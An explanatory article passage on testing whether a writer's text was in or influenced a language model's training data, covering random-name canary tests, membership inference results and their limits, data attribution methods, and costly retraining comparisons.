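A randomly chosen detail can give firmer evidence that a text left a trace. Suppose the beekeeper draws a name for the hive in her essay from a list of 1,000 and gets "Marigold". When a new model comes out, she measures its loss on the same sentence with each of the 1,000 names in turn and ranks the results. If the essay had no influence on the model, even through other people's pages, the draw was independent of the model. However the model ranks the names, only ten can be in the top ten, so the chance that "Marigold" is among them is at most 1%. In general, for *N* possible names and a cutoff at rank *k*:

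false-positive rate ≤ *k* ÷ *N*

Zhang, Das and colleagues propose this test with random strings, which they call canaries, to prove that a model trained on a particular text. They suggest hiding the string in the page's code so that readers won't repeat it, but text extraction would probably remove it. A visible name is more likely to survive. If readers repeat the name, the test still detects her influence but no longer proves that her own page was in the training data.

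A hive's name is safer to test with than an invented mite treatment, which could mislead someone and harm their bees. The test needs access to the model's probabilities, which providers of closed models may not offer. A negative result means little, because a model is unlikely to learn a name from one or two exposures.

### Why membership tests often fail

A membership test uses a model's behaviour to infer whether a given text was in its training data. The simplest version checks whether the model's loss on the text is unusually low. Researchers score these tests by AUC, the probability that a text from the training data ranks above one from outside it, so guessing gives 0.5.

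Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried existing tests on models of 160 million to 12 billion parameters and found that most barely beat guessing. They say this is because models see each text only a few times among a huge number of others, and because texts outside the training data often overlap with texts inside it.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran a much stronger test in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 models of up to 1 billion parameters on different random halves of a dataset, to compare the loss on each text between models that had seen it and models that hadn't. After one pass through a normal amount of data, the AUC stayed below 0.7 at every model size. When a 44-million-parameter model saw half as much data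 twice, the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74, so pages that developers repeat should be easier to detect.

Some earlier studies reported scores of about 0.8. They compared texts from before a model's cutoff with texts from after it, so a test could score well just by detecting differences in dates and topics.

Zhang, Das and colleagues argue that such tests can't prove anything about a commercial model, because nobody outside the company can find out how the model would behave without the text. They imagine that J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and that a developer removed every excerpt of her books from its corpus. The model would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to an alternative such as "Leo Osborne", because reviews and fan pages use the name. A model could likewise learn the Ellerby count from a bee club's guide without training on the essay. Tests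 can also miss a text's influence. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a paraphrase can preserve a text's information without matching its wording.

### Data attribution and retraining

Data attribution is an attempt to identify the training documents responsible for a particular answer. One method, influence functions, uses gradients to estimate how the answer would have changed if a document had counted slightly more or less in training. It requires the model's weights and training data. Liu and colleagues think it requires too much computation for trillions of tokens, so OLMoTrace searches for matching text instead.

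*LMEnt* records which training step introduced each passage to models of up to 1 billion parameters trained on Wikipedia. It also provides thousands of copies of the models saved during training, so researchers can compare a model shortly before and after it was trained on a fact. Each step also includes other passages, however, so a change between two copies doesn't isolate the effect of a single passage.

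The most direct test is to train the same model twice, once with the text and once without it. To measure the beekeeper's whole influence, researchers would also have to remove from the second corpus every page that repeats her claim because of her essay. Training runs differ by chance, so one pair isn't enough. Tice and colleagues paid $35,000 for each of their 6.9-billion-parameter models, and at that price ten pairs would cost $700,000. A commercial model would cost far more, and only its developer has the data and training setup to run the test.

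An outsider can run a cheaper version of this test on an open model. The beekeeper could resume training a saved OLMo model, as Chang and colleagues did, once with her essay added and once without it. Comparing the two results would show how the essay affects that model when it appears in the amount she chooses. The test can't show whether a commercial model ever trained on her page.
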